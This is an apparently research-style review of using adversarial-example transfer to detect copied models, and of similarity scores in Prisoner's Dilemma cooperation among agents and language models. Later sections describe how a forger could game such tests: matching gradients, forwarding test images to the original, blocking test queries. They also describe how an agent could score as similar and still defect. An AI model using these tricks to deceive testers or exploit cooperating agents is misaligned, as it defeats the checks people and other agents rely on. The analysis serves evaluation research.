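Comparing two models' labels only makes sense if both models choose from the same list. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) aims to recognise a copy even after someone has adapted it to another task, such as naming flowers instead of the objects in ImageNet. The method pairs each ordinary image with an adversarial version and measures how far the model's output moves between the two. This produces a list of distances that is the same length for every model, and the similarity of two models is the cosine between their lists.

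Here is an invented example with three pairs of images:

| Model | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Suspect A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Suspect B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| Suspect C | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 |

Suspect A's outputs move on the same pairs as the original's, while B's don't. C gets a perfect score even though its outputs barely move, because a cosine ignores overall size. That might help the method recognise copies made more robust, but this is an inference, and the benchmark below had no such copies. The list of distances also leaves out direction. If one model's answer goes from "dog" to "cat" and another's from "dog" to "truck", the two distances can be equal.

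Li and colleagues set the cut-off for each original at the highest score of any unrelated model. They tested the method on 144 pairs in which one model derived from the other, and counted a success only if the pair scored higher than all 71 unrelated comparison pairs. It succeeded on 132, or 91.7%. The 132 included every fine-tuned, pruned (with connections deleted) or compressed model, and every imitator that shared the original's architecture and had learned from its intermediate activations.

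All 12 failures involved imitators that had a different architecture from the original and had learned only from its outputs. A simpler test, which checked whether the two models gave the same labels to the same adversarial images, also failed on all 12. Li and colleagues write that stealing a model this way is "almost equivalent to retraining it".

That may be too pessimistic. The 12 imitators differed from the successful cases in both architecture and access to activations, so we can't tell which difference hid the copying. They were also less accurate than the other derived models. Lukas's examples did identify DenseNet and VGG imitators that had learned only from a ResNet20's outputs, probably in part because Lukas's search rejected examples that also fooled independent models, whereas Li's used only the original. The cut-off may have contributed too. An imitator with a new architecture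 had to score higher than unrelated models, some of which probably shared the original's architecture, and similar architecture raises transfer by itself. Comparing each imitator with an independent model of the same design might have revealed excess transfer that the cut-off concealed.

Li's group built adversarial images without access to the original's gradients. Their program changed pixels at random and kept the changes that moved the original's outputs further. Accuracy at spotting derived models rose to between 70% and 80% after 20,000 to 60,000 changes, then fell, because the images had begun to fool unrelated models too.

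### Why more examples don't settle it

Ojha's comparison with ordinary attacks used about 4,250 successful adversarial examples, of which 44.2% fooled an independent ResNet-18. The standard error, which is the typical error from having only that many examples, is

√(0.442 × 0.558 / 4,250) ≈ 0.0076

or about 0.8 percentage points. The difference between two models' rates has a standard error of about √2 times that, or 1.1 points. (When both models see the same images, as they did here, the error is usually smaller, because the images that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.) An excess of 6 points is more than five standard errors, so chance in the choice of images can't plausibly explain it.

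But those 4,250 examples measure the difference between two particular networks. An independent model with another design or other training data might have had a rate of 35% or 60%, and testing it on more images would only measure its own rate more precisely. In the ImageNet32 results, the five independent models' rates range from 34% to 61%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. If that test also used 100 examples, about a quarter of the variance is noise from the small number of images, and the rest comes from differences between the models. In Ojha's experiments, independent models of two architectures differed by 26 points in their rates on VGG-19's examples.

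Lukas and colleagues found that independent models trained on CINIC matched the original much less often than those trained on CIFAR-10. A tester who used the CINIC models as a baseline could therefore mistake an independent CIFAR-10 model for a copy.

A likelihood ratio shows how much this spread weakens the evidence. It is the probability of the observed result if the suspect is an imitator, divided by its probability if the suspect is independent. Suppose that imitators exceed the baseline by 6 points on average and other independent models by 0, that both groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that the suspect exceeds the baseline by exactly 6. The likelihood ratio is then

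exp(6² / 2s²)

If the choice of images is the only source of error, s is 1.1. If the models in each group also differ from one another with a standard deviation of τ, then s² = 1.1² + τ². Ten times as many examples would reduce the 1.1 to about 0.35 but would not change τ.

| Spread among models, τ | Likelihood ratio with 4,250 examples | Likelihood ratio with 42,500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | about 3 million | more than 10⁶⁰ |
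| 3 points | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 points | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The odds of copying after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the tester initially put the chance of copying at one in ten, a ratio of 5.8 raises it to 39%, while a ratio of 1.2 raises it only to 12%. An excess that was overwhelming evidence in the first row is very weak evidence when the spread is 10 points.

Matching independent models to the suspect's design and data, as far as these are known, reduces the relevant spread. Several such models are better than one because they show how much spread remains. They can't remove it, because the suspect is still a single model that may be far from the average. Some of the spread arises because certain networks are easier to fool with any adversarial example. A control with examples from an unrelated network, like the one Ojha's group ran, should remove much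 of that part.

Better examples help more than extra ones. At ε = 0.025 on CIFAR-10, the average gap between Lukas's imitators and independent models was about 30 points. If each group had a total spread of 10 points, a suspect at the imitators' average would give a likelihood ratio of exp(30² / 200), or about 90. Such ratios assume that scores follow a bell curve. Five or ten models are too few to check that assumption far from the average, so it is unwise to trust a very large ratio.

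### Training for the test

The calculation also assumes that nobody trained the suspect with the test in mind. A developer who wants a model to look like the original could try to copy the original's input gradients as well as its outputs. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, introduced a method that does this, which they call KDIGA. It adds a penalty to the usual distillation loss:

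λ · ‖∇ₓL(imitator) − ∇ₓL(original)‖

The penalty is the length of the difference between the two models' input gradients at each training image, weighted by λ. It was meant to pass robustness from the original to the imitator. On CIFAR-10, a small network that copied an adversarially trained one had 5.97% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 with ordinary distillation and 17.81% with KDIGA. KDIGA also slightly improved its accuracy on clean images.

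Shao and colleagues attacked each network directly and didn't test whether examples made on one fooled the other, so the claim that matching gradients would raise transfer is an inference. The linear approximation from Demontis's group gives it some support, but in that approximation transfer depends on the size of the receiving model's gradient as well as its direction, and KDIGA may affect size more than direction.

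The measured gaps between the gradients are hard to interpret because an adversarially trained original usually has small gradients, so an imitator can close most of the gap just by shrinking its own. Suppose the original's gradient is (0.3, 0) and the imitator's is (0, 4). The difference has length 4.01. If the imitator's gradient shrinks to (0, 0.3), the difference falls to 0.42, although the two are still perpendicular. In the measurements, the average length of the difference was 4.10 for a small network trained without the original, 1.96 after ordinary distillation, 0.59 with KDIGA, and 0.57 with a method that trains the imitator on adversarial images and never compares gradients.

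Shao's group also prove a limit on how far the two models' losses can differ on an altered image. The limit is the sum of both models' losses on the clean image, the gradient difference multiplied by the budget ε, and a measure of how far each model departs from linearity near that image. At ε = 8/255, the KDIGA network's departure from linearity alone contributes 4.9. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the theorem allows the original to classify an image correctly while the imitator does worse than guessing.

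A KDIGA imitator can become more robust to attack than its original. A ResNet-18 trained with KDIGA to imitate an ordinary vision transformer had 32.7% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.003, against 24.6% for the transformer and 2.9% for a ResNet-18 trained by ordinary distillation. Fewer adversarial examples might then transfer to the imitator, even if its gradients align well with the original's. To raise a transfer score reliably, a forger would probably have to make the imitator match the direction of the original's gradients and remain as vulnerable to attack as the original, which no study covered here has tried.

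The forger would also need the original's gradients. Someone who receives only probabilities could estimate them by slightly changing one colour value at a time, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so this would take about that many extra queries per image. A method needing fewer queries might be to recognise the test images, forward them to the original and return its answers. This too is untested.

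These two tricks deceive the tester in different ways. A model that has learned the original's gradients responds like the original near the data, so the score accurately reflects the input-output map there and misleads only someone who infers more than that. A model that forwards the test images to the original may not resemble it on any other input.

Lowering the score seems easier, since adversarial training was enough to hide a real copy from Lukas's test. The copy's owner could also block images that look like a test, or return random answers to them. Lukas and colleagues tested a detector for such images. When ε was 0.025 or less, it ranked a test image as more suspicious than an ordinary one only 67% of the time, so it would have turned away many ordinary users. Larger changes were easier to detect, which gives the tester another reason to keep ε small.

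### An agent that scores high and still defects

An agent could benefit from forging a similarity score when other agents base decisions on it. Oesterheld and colleagues study such a case in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), where two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, cooperating gives the other player 3 points, and defecting gives the defector 1 point. Each player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

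Oesterheld and colleagues add a stage before the game. Each player submits a policy to act on its behalf, and each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are. In the simplest case, a policy consists of a single threshold. It cooperates if the number is no higher than the threshold and defects otherwise. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

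If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets 3 points. Suppose the first player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so the first policy cooperates 80% of the time and the second 90%. The first player's average payoff is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9, down from 3. Neither player gains by changing its threshold, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

This works because the number measures the rule that decides the action, so a player can't become more inclined to defect without also looking more different. A transfer rate on photographs doesn't measure that rule. An agent could copy the other's image classifier, including its adversarial weaknesses, and still always defect in this game. A score based on the classifiers would be as high as for a true copy, so the other agent would cooperate and get 0 points while the defector got 4. Nobody has run this experiment,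 but the conclusion follows from the payoffs. It also agrees with the paper's result that a constant score, which is uninformative, leaves only the equilibria of the original game, which here means that both defect.

The score doesn't have to be perfect to support cooperation. Suppose it detects a defector with probability q, in which case the other agent defects too, and never flags a cooperator. Defecting then yields 3(1 − q) + 1 on average, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if q is above one third. Noise doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation either. In the threshold model, multiplying the noise by ten changes nothing if both players also multiply their thresholds by ten. An imprecise measure of the decision rule can therefore support cooperation when a very precise measure of image classification can't.

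Some language models already respond to similarity scores that have little to do with the decision. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never above that. Each rate comes from only ten answers.

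Kundu and colleagues then calculated scores from the models' answers to existing tests, including moral dilemmas, science questions and personality tests. The choice of test made little or no difference to cooperation, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. An agent that trusts a score regardless of its origin would be easy to exploit.

Some of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu's group built an equilibrium concept on a related idea, in which b is the probability that the other player switches whenever you do. With the payoffs above, switching from cooperation to defection gives 3(1 − b) + 1 on average, so cooperation is stable if b is at least one third. Decision theorists dispute whether an agent should reason this way, since its choice doesn't cause the other player's. Even those who accept the reasoning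 need the right value of b, and a 60% transfer rate on photographs doesn't justify setting b to 0.6.

Two agents could share internal features and still choose differently. They could compute the same estimate of how similar they are, in the same neurons, while one agent's final layer turns a high estimate into "cooperate" and the other's turns it into "defect". Klabunde's group found a milder form of this in robust image classifiers, whose final layers caused much of their disagreement. Even an exact copy may choose differently if its user gives it different instructions.

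A relevant score would compare what the agents do in the game. Oesterheld and colleagues tested neural networks in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma and measured the average distance between the two policies' actions over many sampled situations, including different values of the similarity score. They first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against random opponents, then let the two networks adapt to each other in turn. In 26 of 28 runs, the pair ended up partially cooperating. The average payoff was −2.77, where full cooperation gives −1 and full defection −5. Without the first stage, networks generally ended up defecting.

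The researchers warn that an agent that learns to tell copies from random opponents may not be prepared for an uncooperative opponent that has also been trained. A transfer test has the same problem when the independent models it uses for comparison are too unlike the suspect. One untested remedy would be to build adversarial examples in the game by searching for small changes to the payoffs, the rules or the reported score that flip one agent's choice, then checking whether they also flip the other's. Passing this test would not guarantee that the agents agree in the game they are about to play, because a defector could behave like its partner in every test and differ only in that game.
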